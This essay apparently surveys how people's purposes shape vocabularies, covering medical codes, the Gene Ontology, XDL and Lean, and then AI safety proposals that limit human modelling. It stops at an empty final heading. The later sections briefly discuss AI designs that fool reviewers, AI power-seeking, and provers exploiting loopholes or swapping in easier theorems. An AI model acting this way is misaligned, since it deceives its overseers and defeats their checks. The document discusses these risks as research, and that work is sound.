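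Hospitals in the United States also use a version of the ICD for billing, so they often have to convert between ICD and SNOMED codes. Researchers did this for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, a score that estimates a patient's risk of dying from their other illnesses. *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index* reports 695 codes on which the original ICD lists and the new SNOMED lists disagreed. In 560 cases, they disagreed because several ICD codes had become a single SNOMED code. Of these, 138 picked up relevant conditions that the original lists had missed, while 422 added irrelevant ones. These figures are counts of codes rather than patients, so they do not show how many people's scores would change.

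*Comparison of Mayo Clinic Coding Systems* tested three systems against a manual review of medical records for Parkinsonism. SNOMED CT found the largest share of the true cases, so a doctor looking for patients to invite for treatment might prefer it. HICDA, an older hospital system, was best at leaving out people who did not have the condition, which might make it the better choice for a researcher who needs a group without false cases.

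### More drinkers with a disorder

Changing the classes can alter a study's results even if the data stay the same. For example, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-IV, had two diagnoses for problem drinking. Alcohol abuse required one of four criteria, and alcohol dependence required three of seven. In 2013, DSM-5 replaced both with a single diagnosis, alcohol use disorder, which requires any two of 11 criteria. The new list drops legal problems and adds craving.

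Suppose a man often drinks more than he intended and has repeatedly failed to cut down, but meets none of the other criteria. He had no diagnosis under DSM-IV, because both of his criteria belong to dependence, which required three. Under DSM-5 he has alcohol use disorder. A woman whose only problem is that she sometimes drives after drinking had a diagnosis of abuse under DSM-IV but has none under DSM-5.

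The revision could therefore have raised or lowered the total, depending on how many people of each kind there were. Keet cites a 2015 comparison by Lundin and colleagues that applied the different criteria to the same data and found more people with a disorder under DSM-5. She attributes the rise mainly to the lower threshold and the additional criteria. A graph that used each edition's criteria in turn could show an increase in alcohol disorders around 2013 even if nobody's drinking had changed.

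The lower threshold might suit a doctor who wants to offer help early, while an insurer or a researcher studying severe addiction might prefer the higher one, so the difference does not show that either edition is wrong. Keet cites Wakefield, who blamed the change on both social factors and scientific disagreement.

### The Gene Ontology's changing answers

Researchers have measured the effect of revisions much more systematically in biology. The Gene Ontology (GO) is a vocabulary for what genes do, with branches for molecular functions, larger biological processes and locations in the cell. GO uses "function" to mean an activity, whereas BFO uses it to mean a disposition. Biologists annotate genes by linking each one to the GO terms that describe it.

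The main use of GO is enrichment analysis. A laboratory may find several hundred genes that are unusually active in people with influenza. Software then looks for GO terms linked to more of these genes than chance would explain. If many are linked to "immune system process", the researchers have a clue about what the genes are doing. About 10,000 articles a year use such methods, according to *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026).

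The terms reflect the interests of the people who wrote them. *A review on Gene Ontology evaluations* (Pitarch, Chagoyen and colleagues, 2025) describes how GO began as a collaboration between databases on fruit flies, mice and yeast, and at first covered mainly the biology of those organisms. Researchers who studied other subjects then added the terms they needed. In 2011, for instance, the number of terms for heart development rose from 12 to 280.

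Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, tested how much such changes matter. They took 104 lists of genes associated with diseases, based on more than 23,000 human samples, and repeated the enrichment analysis with versions of GO from 2004 to 2015. They compared each result with the one from March 2015 using the Jaccard index:

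J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of terms that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 if the results are identical and 0 if they share no terms.

Tomczak and colleagues found a median index of 0.27 for the 2004 version of the ontology when they kept the annotations of January 2015. When they changed only the annotations, the median stayed between 0.04 and 0.1 for every version up to 2010. Changes to the annotations, which link genes to terms, therefore affected the index even more than changes to the terms.

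Influenza shows how the two combine. Biologists have known since 1981 that an infected body produces interferon-gamma, a protein that activates many defensive genes. But GO had no term for "response to interferon-gamma" until March 2008. Up to 2011, annotators had linked only 15 human genes to it, and just two of these were on the influenza list of 967 genes. In 2012 the number of linked genes rose to 87, and the analysis detected the response for the first time. Tomczak and colleagues suggest that the 2009 influenza pandemic was responsible, since the number of articles on influenza nearly doubled between 2008 and 2010. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the pandemic influenced the interpretation of an old experiment.

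However, an analysis can score low even if it keeps all its old conclusions, because adding many new ones lowers the index. The influenza list had four significant terms in 2004 and 112 in 2015, so the index could not have exceeded 4/112, or about 0.04, even if all four had still been significant. The index also does not count it as a match when a closely related term replaces an old one. The 2015 influenza result was better than the 2004 result because it included a response that biologists already knew about.

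Jacobson, Sedeño-Cortés and Pavlidis (2018), in *Monitoring changes in the Gene Ontology*, reached a milder conclusion with a larger sample. For 2,573 published gene lists, they compared the result each would have given around its publication date with the result in January 2018. They counted a result as stable if its old and new versions were more alike than 95% of comparisons between unrelated lists. Overall, 53% of the results were stable, with 71% stable for the most recent lists and 38% for the oldest. This standard is lenient, and in some cases a similarity index of about 0.01 was enough to meet it. The two studies are therefore compatible, since results can change a great deal and still resemble their earlier versions more than they resemble results from an unrelated experiment.

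These two are the latest studies of stability over time that Pitarch and colleagues describe in their 2025 review, but GO has changed considerably since. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, report that its editors added 768 terms and removed 4,173 between November 2022 and July 2025, leaving 39,906. The editors removed "negative regulation of necrotic cell death", for example, because they judged that it described what researchers observe when they disturb a cell, not a process that the cell's genes encode. Aleksander and colleagues warn that results will change most in the areas with the largest revisions, and ask researchers to state which release they used.

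### When a purpose becomes a bias

Keet includes purpose in her list but doubts whether it belongs there. Choosing a yes/no field for ventilation is an engineering decision and does not distort what anybody knows about ventilators. The doubt seems justified, because every vocabulary leaves something out, as Davis and colleagues argued. If every omission made for a purpose were a bias, all vocabularies would be biased, and users would learn nothing from hearing that one was biased.

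It is more useful to judge a choice by the purpose its designers declared. CODO's simple data fields are a reasonable choice for an ontology meant for recording cases. COVoc is meant for sorting papers, and some of those papers were about women, so its lack of a class for female patients is a fault even by its own standard.

This test fails if the declared purpose is not the real one, or if a choice quietly favours one side. Keet's example is the Dirty War Index, which was presented as a way to inform public health in armed conflicts. The index counted former soldiers as civilians, although its source had kept the two groups apart, which made one party to the conflict look better. Someone who wanted to know how many civilians had died would be misled, even if the classes served the people who chose them. The argument for calling obesity a disease is different, because the experts openly gave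 the benefits of the classification as their main reason, so an insurer can see that reason and reject it.

Whether a classification reflects a bias or a sensible decision about retrieval matters less once people use the data for another purpose. There is a good reason for SNOMED CT to classify a fracture of the radius and ulna under both bones, but a researcher who adds up the totals for each bone will still count some patients twice. It helps the researcher to know that such fractures are classified this way.

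Keet plans to develop a way of recording explicit choices inside the ontology, since users often never see the paper that explains them. CODO's developers had already done this once, by noting that their class "Mild and very mild COVID-19" followed a category set by the Indian government. However, they would have been unlikely to add a similar note about spouses if they had not considered that other relatives might matter.

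## Task languages for laboratory chemistry and formal mathematics

A task language is a vocabulary people use to tell a machine what to do next, whereas medical and biological codes record what has already happened. A badly chosen term in a task language can therefore ruin a batch of chemicals or set a program to prove the wrong theorem. XDL, from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, is a language for writing instructions that robots follow to make chemical compounds. Lean is a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. *MolLean* (2026), which proposes a checkable language for reasoning about molecules, discusses both among its predecessors.

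### How XDL describes a synthesis

Mehr and colleagues (2020) designed XDL to describe a synthesis without describing the robot. A compiler then adapts the description to a particular machine. The compiler for the Glasgow group's own robot, the Chemputer, is called the Chempiler. According to the review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), the Chempiler translates an XDL file and a graph of the robot's parts and connections into low-level instructions. Chemistry World's *Universal chemistry software can turn words into chemicals* reported that the group had made several compounds this way, including the anaesthetic lidocaine.

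An XDL file has three mandatory sections, as *ReFF* (2024), a paper on getting language models to follow prescribed formats, explains:

- Hardware declares the vessels, such as a reactor, a filter, a separator for liquids that don't mix, and a rotary evaporator. These are "virtual" vessels, which the compiler matches to real glassware.
- Reagents declares every substance in the procedure. An entry can include the substance's role, such as solvent or catalyst.
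- Procedure lists the steps in order. Common ones are Add, Transfer, Stir, HeatChill, Separate, Filter, WashSolid, Dry and Evaporate.

"Solvent" is a role in BFO's sense too, since water can be the solvent in one reaction and a starting material in another without changing physically.

### Cleaning two grams of benzoic acid

Suppose a teacher has 2 grams of benzoic acid, a food preservative, with a little table salt mixed in. Benzoic acid dissolves much better in hot water than in cold, while salt dissolves well in both, so the teacher can dissolve everything in hot water, cool the solution until the benzoic acid crystallizes, and filter off the crystals. The table gives a simplified version of this procedure with XDL's step names. The procedure uses a single filter vessel that the robot can heat and cool.

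| Step | Settings | What depends on laboratory practice or goals |
|---|---|---|
| Add | benzoic acid, 2 g | the name ignores the salt |
| Add | water, 100 mL | water serves as the solvent |
| HeatChill | 95 °C, 15 minutes | somebody judged this long enough to dissolve the solid |
| HeatChill | 5 °C, 1 hour | somebody judged this long enough for crystals to form |
| Filter | none | the solid is the product and the liquid is waste |
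| WashSolid | cold water, 10 mL | washing removes what the teacher doesn't want |
| Dry | 2 hours | how dry is dry enough depends on the use |

The settings are masses, volumes, temperatures and times, and the robot needs no information about the teacher to follow them. But whether the liquid is waste depends on what the teacher wants. If the teacher wanted the salt, the same filtration would leave the liquid as the product and the crystals as waste. XDL sends the liquid to waste unless the procedure names another vessel for it. Some robots have the distinction built into their plumbing. *Autonomous execution of highly reactive chemical transformations in the Schlenkputer* includes a diagram of a related robot with a waste outlet.

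The words "purify" and "yield" don't appear in the procedure, although the whole procedure is a purification. About 0.2 grams of benzoic acid stays dissolved in 100 mL of water at 5 °C, so the teacher can recover at most about 1.8 of the original 2 grams, a yield of 90%. A balance can measure the 1.8 grams, but the yield is meaningful only because someone has decided that benzoic acid is the product.

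The chemist's goal is most explicit in Separate, the step for two liquids that don't mix, which has a "purpose" setting with values such as "extract" and "wash". For both, the robot adds a solvent, mixes the liquids, lets them settle and drains one layer. After an extraction the product is in the added solvent, but after a wash it is still in the original liquid. SUMO's axiom for Device omits purpose, which appears only in the English documentation. XDL makes purpose a formal term, but it only determines which layer to keep, so the robot can act on it without a model of the chemist.

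A human chemist would also check the flask after 15 minutes and keep heating if some solid remained. *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer* (2025) describes adding conditional execution to XDL, so that a procedure can take different paths depending on what happens. Somebody still has to translate "until it has dissolved" into a sensor reading and a threshold.

### From written procedures to XDL

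Most chemists publish their procedures as prose, which software has to translate. The patent document *Automated Chemical Synthesis Platform* describes a method that converts the prose into XDL or a similar language, optionally turns the result back into prose for a person to inspect, and compares the equipment the procedure needs with what the robot has. The equipment check would catch a missing filter, but to catch an instruction to throw away the wrong layer, the person reading the prose has to know which layer contains the product.

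Good translation also depends on how much the original text contains. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) points out that turning a synthesis plan into a working procedure still takes people considerable effort. They have to specify the order of adding reagents, the reaction times, the temperature changes, and how to isolate and purify the product.

Published scores give only a rough idea of how well the translation works. *ChemActor* (2025) trains a language model to convert written procedures into structured sequences of actions, and reports that it outperformed a baseline model by 10%. Its action sequences are not XDL, and improvement over a baseline doesn't measure how many of the procedures a robot could run. *ReFF* uses XDL, but to test whether language models can keep to a format. A file with all three sections correctly formatted could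 still give the wrong temperature, such as heating the benzoic acid to 950 °C instead of 95 °C.

### Lean and the value of 1/0

The terms in a theorem about prime numbers don't need a person to give them meaning the way "waste" does. They come from mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proved results for Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. But as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) emphasizes, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what somebody wanted to know.

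The two can differ because of conventions that designers chose for convenience. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so mathlib needs a value for 1/0, and its developers chose 0. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. The official Lean documentation page *Natural numbers* includes a one-word proof that 5 − 10 = 0, although with integers the answer is −5.

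In *37*, an exchange on the Lean community's forum, Buzzard (2020) complained that to a mathematician 1/0 is "just junk", and that computer scientists return 0 because it is "more convenient computationally". He had just put an arbitrary 37 into mathlib where the software required a default value, and nobody had minded. Returning 0 saves mathematicians work too, because the rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c then holds even when c is zero, so users don't have to prove that c is not zero each time they apply it.

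*Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects some odd results, including a theorem that gives the value of the Riemann zeta function at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. These theorems do not make Lean inconsistent. Mathlib's division is a function that differs from textbook division only when the divisor is zero. As with Gruber's metre, people chose the convention, but a program can use it without representing those people.

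It can still change the meaning of a task. Suppose somebody asks whether any real number has a reciprocal equal to zero. The answer is no, but the obvious translation into Lean is a true statement:

∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0

1. Take x = 0.
2. By mathlib's convention, 1/0 = 0.
3. So there is a real number x with 1/x = 0.

The intended question needs an extra condition:

∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0

This version is false, and a prover can prove its negation. Textbooks leave out the condition because no reader would consider dividing by zero.

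The type of number matters as well. In Lean, division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1/2 × 2 is 0 for natural numbers and 1 for fractions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems in Lean maintained by Google DeepMind, warns against writing such a question with a blank for the answer. The answer filled in may then determine which type the question is about, so Lean could accept either 0 or 1. The maintainers now fix the type of the answer in advance.

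### A true theorem with a false translation

A problem from the 2017 Putnam competition, an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates, shows how a misplaced bracket and a convention can combine. Problem B3 concerns a series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Contestants had to prove that if f(2/3) = 3/2, then f(1/2) is irrational. Suppose that somebody translating the problem into Lean writes the last expression as "f 1/2", without brackets around the fraction. The statement then turns out to be false:

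1. Lean reads "f 1/2" as f(1) divided by 2.
2. f(1) is the sum of all the coefficients, c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + ….
3. If only finitely many coefficients were 1, f(2/3) would be a fraction whose denominator is a power of 3, so it could not equal 3/2. Infinitely many coefficients must therefore be 1, and their sum diverges.
4. Mathlib gives a divergent sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 is 0, which is rational.

Some coefficients satisfy the condition, so the Lean version makes a false claim about them, even though the competition problem is correct. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model coordinates several others. The system can return a checked disproof when the statement it has to prove is false.

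### Where the mistakes come from

The Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 statements. By 2026 its maintainers had corrected 291 that did not mean what they should. They sorted the mistakes by origin.

| Origin of the mistake | Number corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's syntax | 9 | a bracket in the wrong place |
| Lean's types and operations | 103 | a definition of "all coefficients are odd" that no polynomial could satisfy |
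| misrepresentation of the text | 140 | a missing hypothesis |
| an unstated convention in the text | 23 | a question meant only for sufficiently large numbers |
| misreporting in the literature | 15 | "equal to" where an earlier paper had "at most" |
| a mathematical error in the source | 1 | a missing upper bound |

The definition of odd coefficients failed because a polynomial in mathlib has a coefficient for every power of x. In 3x + 1, the coefficients 1 and 3 are odd, but the coefficient of x² is 0, which is even. The corrected definition covers only the powers up to the highest one that occurs in the polynomial.

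Lean's syntax and conventions account for 112 of the 291 mistakes, or 38%. Leaving 1/0 undefined would have prevented only some of the 291, since people can forget a hypothesis in any formal language. The table includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched more systematically, in 13 versions of five collections of problems for testing theorem provers. Their software issued 4,833 warnings, of which 1,518 concerned possible division by zero and 796 concerned subtraction of natural numbers. Most of these warnings don't establish a fault, since a statement may exclude zero in a way the software doesn't detect. The same problem can also appear in several versions and be counted more than once. In 398 cases the software had firmer, machine-checked evidence of a fault, but half of these were unproved assumptions in one collection, ProverBench.

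Faulty statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two language models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) points out that a model gets full credit for proving a much simplified version of a problem. It also found 16 unprovable statements in miniF2F, one of the most widely used collections.

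### Proofs of what the problem said

In November 2025, Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, proved the Lean version of problem 124 on a website of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean forum whether this was a big deal, and Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm that the statement was correct.

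His caution was justified. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had "omitted a key hypothesis". Without that hypothesis, the problem followed from a known result, and Aristotle solved it within hours.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, which seems unfair to whoever wrote the Lean version. Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, believed that the Lean version faithfully captured the conjecture on the website, or a slightly stronger one. Tao traced the omission to Erdős. The Lean version did add an unintended hypothesis of its own, but according to *Formal Conjectures* the proof didn't use it.

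Problem 728 had a loophole too. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. Both a and b must exceed a fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n, where C is any positive constant. Setting a = b = n works trivially for large n, because both products equal n! · n! and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n. The corrected Lean version rules this out by also limiting how far a + b may exceed n to a multiple of log n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle produced a formal proof in January 2026, and calls 728 the first recognized Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

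Sometimes a proof reveals that a word is ambiguous. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems, and it settled nine. Two of these involved the "density" of a set, the share of whole numbers in it. As we count higher, this share may approach a limit, called the natural density, or it may keep rising and falling, in which case the set has only a lower and an upper density. The system's first proofs used natural density. The problems' wording then changed to "lower density" in one case and "upper density" in the other, and the system solved the new versions too.

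In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) judge the nine results more strictly. Bloom runs the Erdős website. The nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. They note that the lower density question in one of the density problems is still open.

Problem 57 by the British mathematician Ben Green is whether two collections of functions on a group are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version in which the functions take real values, but Green told the researchers that he had meant complex values. They then used a numerical experiment to find a possible counterexample in a group with three elements, and the system proved that it refutes the intended conjecture. Mathematicians can't ask Erdős, who died in 1996, about his problems, so they have to work out what he meant from his papers.

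A quick disproof can also expose a bad translation. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports several faulty statements found this way in the Formal Conjectures collection, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. Mathematicians had already proved the real conjecture, so the fault had to be in the Lean version. When a system disproves the formal version of an open conjecture, somebody has to read the statement to find out whether the result is a discovery or a translation error.

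A translation can be unsuitable even if it is not easy to prove and cannot be disproved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped Vaught's conjecture, a question in logic, from its set of open problems because the formal version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis. The conjecture implies that certain theories have either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis rules out any number in between. Lean's axioms don't settle the continuum hypothesis, so a prover could neither prove the formal version this way nor disprove it.

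### Checking the statement

Adamczewski and Bloom use a program called Comparator to prevent a prover from changing its task by replacing the theorem with an easier one or redefining one of its terms. Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. But Comparator can't check whether the trusted file states the intended problem correctly. For the 18 conjectures that software had translated for their benchmark, Bloom himself compared each statement with the original problem.

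Another method is to test definitions on easy cases. The Formal Conjectures collection includes 2,144 test statements for this purpose. Tsoukalas and colleagues used software to translate 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and required AlphaProof Nexus to prove that the first few terms of each sequence were correct before it attempted the conjecture. This check tests the definition of the sequence, not the claim about it. *OEIS Open* (2026), which uses the same set, rates the risk of mistranslation as relatively low because the conjectures mostly involve integers and elementary operations. That is plausible, but subtraction that stops at zero causes trouble in whole-number arithmetic.

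Language models can also check a formal statement against the original text. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. The warnings could still save time if a person reviews them.

Letting a model approve its own translations is riskier. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three faulty statements that survived several rounds of a model's own review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve, which isn't valid in general if the curve both rises and falls. The model kept failing to find a proof and proposed increasingly drastic changes, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and check it again if attempts to prove it keep failing.

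A correct conclusion can also rest on unintended assumptions. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6-Sol spent eight days translating almost an entire algebra paper into Lean. In the process, the model found and repaired gaps in the original arguments that several AI reviews had missed. But a later check against the manuscript showed that the Lean proof of the main theorem needed, in two places, extra hypotheses that did not follow from the paper's assumptions.

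These checks reduce mistakes but do not eliminate them. When the maintainers of Formal Conjectures audited a frozen sample of 100 statements after its release, they found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven had changed slightly but were no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

### What the user has to supply

An XDL procedure lists the steps a robot must carry out without giving the reasons for them, while a Lean statement specifies only what must be proved, so the prover has to find the method.

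| | XDL | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine receives | a list of operations | a statement to prove |
| Who chooses the method | the chemist | the prover |
| What software can check | the format of the file and the robot's equipment | every step of the proof |
| What the user supplies | the product, the route to it and what to discard | the hypotheses, any new definitions and the reason for wanting the theorem |

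Because the chemist chooses the steps, the robot has little opportunity to satisfy the instructions in an unexpected way. It may follow them perfectly and produce nothing useful, but the chemist will often notice, since an empty filter or a wrong melting point is evidence independent of the XDL file. A prover searches through many possible methods, so it can find any loophole in the formal statement. The resulting proof is valid, and only somebody who compares the statement with the original question can see the problem.

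Even a correct statement may omit something the user wants. If the task is to find the smallest number with some property, a prover could define its answer as "the smallest number with that property" and prove that this is correct. *Formal Conjectures* acknowledges that Lean can't check whether an answer is mathematically meaningful. Similarly, when Maestro writes software and proves it correct, the formal specification may require only that a list comes out sorted, although the user also asked for a particular sorting method. Li and colleagues therefore have a language model reject programs that pass the tests but use the wrong algorithm or run too slowly.

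Restricted AI would face the same difficulty. A theorem prover can work on Ben Green's problem 57 without a model of Green, but it would have needed either such a model or a message from him to discover that he meant complex-valued functions.

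## Task languages for AI restricted from modelling people

Some AI safety researchers would like systems much more powerful than theorem provers to know as little about people as theorem provers do. Such a system might prove theorems, design machine parts or plan a railway without a human model. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) set out the case for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, where they also count models that imitate human thinking as human models.

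### Why leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI has no model of people. Suppose engineers test an AI on invented data before it designs a transport network for a new city. Its test designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the AI has no model of people, its designs can look good to the engineers only by being good or by luck. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that looks good but isn't. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers instead of the subject.

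Suppose that one design in ten is good, and that reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If the AI learns to make bad designs so persuasive that reviewers approve 60% of them, only 14% of the approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

Leaving out human models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. When engineers reject odd designs and adjust the system until its output passes, they are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when somebody revises the system.

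They also argue that a programming error that reverses the sign of a system's goal is probably less dangerous when the goal is about puzzles than when it is about human welfare. They add that a good psychological model makes it easier to deceive people, and that a very detailed model of a person might itself be conscious, in which case running it could cause suffering.

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version of the idea called STEM AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it was not modelling anything else.

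### What the proposals give up

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive. A system without human models is hard to use, because somebody has to turn vague wishes into exact tasks, and explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about. They see no obvious way to automate this step without modelling humans. Human models may also make systems better at many jobs. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, since it is worth doing only if it is done very well.

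Restricting a system in this way also limits how people can supervise it. If they inspect its reasoning and correct what they dislike, it can learn about them from the corrections.

Hubinger also expected that the best possible STEM AI would still seek resources or power in ways that conflict with human interests, so its safety would depend on training that stopped such behaviour from developing. He added that a system that thought only about science could build another that thought about people. STEM AI could not help with research on aligning AI with human wishes, which requires thinking about humans, so it might speed up technology without making the technology easier to control. But he pointed out that advances in fields such as protein folding could be enormously valuable by themselves.

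Both proposals leave people to translate wishes into tasks, so they depend on a suitable task language. Two later projects described in more detail what languages for advanced AI should be able to express, although neither tries to prevent those languages from describing people.

### Scientist AI and records of what people said

Scientist AI is a design for a system that answers questions about the world without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe its language. The basic unit is a statement, which can be in English, mathematics or code and must be either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies. "Hello!" does not, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" does. Users can combine statements with "and" and "not". Given a context x and a statement y, the predictor returns a probability:

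Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x)

Pₙ is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign to y, starting from a broad set of theories and taking account of all n records in the training data.

For the bracket discussed below, x could describe a metal bar and a load, and y could be "the bar bends permanently". The predictor would estimate how likely that is, and separate software would have to use such estimates to search for a good design.

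The language's most important distinction is between facts and communication acts. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the training data records only that the website claimed this, with the source and date. "The Earth is flat" is a separate statement, to which the predictor has to assign a probability. Only direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements enter the data as facts. Bengio and colleagues want the system to explain what people write instead of imitating it, because imitating people could mean imitating their goals.

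Most of the language's records therefore name somebody who said something, and its statements can also describe people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs, which the predictor can only infer. The predictor is supposed to be safe because its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so it should have no reason to deceive anyone, however well it understands them. The design also uses that understanding to screen answers. Before releasing an answer, the software asks the predictor how much the answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large.

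An earlier paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), left open which language the system's theories should use. It proposed that a theory's initial probability should fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down. If each extra bit halves the probability, a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out about a thousand times less likely (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But the number of bits depends on the language's vocabulary. Theories about devices are shorter, and therefore start out more probable, in a language with a single word for "device" than in one that has to describe devices in terms of shapes and forces.

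Enough data can overcome such a head start. Still, the head start is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper's aim of a "broad and epistemically neutral" starting point. Somebody has to choose the words, and that choice favours some theories before any evidence comes in.

Scientist AI is still in development. The 2026 paper gives requirements for converting raw text into facts and communication acts, but no finished method. LawZero (2026), which is developing the system, announced in July that it will train and evaluate the core components using computing resources donated by the chip company NVIDIA.

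### ARIA's common modelling language

The British research agency ARIA is paying for a more mathematical language. One aim of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for the programme she directs, is a "meta-ontology", a common foundation in which specialists can express and combine their own modelling languages. An engineer could describe a pump with differential equations and its software as a series of discrete steps, then reason about the two together. ARIA has asked its theory teams for the languages' syntax (the rules for writing descriptions) and formal semantics (an exact account of what the descriptions mean).

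The languages have to cover three things. A world model describes how a system behaves. A specification describes which behaviour is acceptable. A certificate is evidence, which a program can check efficiently, that the system meets the specification. One of Ammann's examples of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. If the comparison is a difference, this could be written as:

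P(harm | the system acts) − P(harm | it does nothing) ≤ ε

A theorem prover can work with this formula once somebody has defined "harm" and chosen ε. Ammann thinks the people affected should help choose the acceptable level of risk, and the programme funds research on how to combine their preferences. She also observes that as machines do more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to check these most carefully.

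This plan does not exclude models of people. Its possible applications include epidemics, hospital triage and robots that work around people, as well as machine parts and cryptography. A designer could use ARIA's languages to write a specification that never mentions people, or to describe how a crowd leaves a stadium.

The programme's plans for who will use the languages have also changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled plans to fund specialized AI systems because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills. This is also a problem for STEM AI, since a system trained only on technical problems has to compete with general models that have also learned from human writing.

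### Selection, mention and prediction

People can be present in a vocabulary in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

- **Selection:** people's purposes determined which categories the vocabulary contains.
- **Mention:** a term's definition refers to agents or their intentions.
- **Prediction:** to apply a term, a program has to estimate what somebody believes, wants or will do, because neither the description of the case nor a stored record supplies the answer.

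Only prediction requires a human model. Selection affects every engineered vocabulary, so if it led to prediction, no task language could do without human models. The word "gram" shows why it does not:

1. People adopted the gram because they wanted to compare amounts of things, often in order to trade them.
2. To apply the term, a program needs a test, such as putting the object on a balance and reading the number.
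3. The reading depends on the object and the balance. It would be the same if people had adopted the unit for a different reason.
4. A program that can carry out the test can therefore apply the term correctly without any information about traders.

One such term is enough to show that selection does not entail prediction, but the argument depends on a complete test. If an engineer asks for the mass of a bracket, it may be unclear whether to include the screws. A colleague would guess from the engineer's reason for asking, which means using a model of a person. The program can avoid using such a model only if somebody has already settled the question or if it can prompt the engineer to specify.

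A term can also refer to a person without requiring a program to predict anything about people. The definition of "author" refers to a person, but a program can find an author's name in a catalogue. Other terms can require prediction even though they don't mention anybody. To follow the order "stack the blocks neatly", for example, a program may have to predict what a person would consider neat.

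### Comfortable chairs and safe shelves

The third step of the argument fails for "comfortable", because whether a chair is comfortable depends on how people feel when they sit in it. A manufacturer can ask 200 people to try a range of chairs and turn the results into limits on the height, angle and softness of the seat. A program can then apply "comfortable" by checking measurements. But the manufacturer has only predicted people's reactions in advance, and only for chairs like the ones they tried. If the program invents a chair that supports the sitter by the shins, the chair may fall within the limits even though nobody could bear it for long. To notice the problem, the program would need a model of the sitter.

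"Safe" is more complicated because it combines several questions. People have to decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk is acceptable, choices they can make once and write down, as Ammann's programme assumes. Somebody also has to estimate how likely the harm is. This may require only physics for a shelf inside a sealed machine, but for a shelf in a child's bedroom it requires predicting whether the child will climb on it.

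A designer can often replace such a prediction with a fixed rule, for example by assuming that a 30-kilogram child will hang from the shelf. The program then needs only the corresponding force, just under 300 newtons. The rule is still a prediction about children, but the designer makes it instead of the program, so the designer must have thought of children climbing the shelf.

### A bracket in three vocabularies

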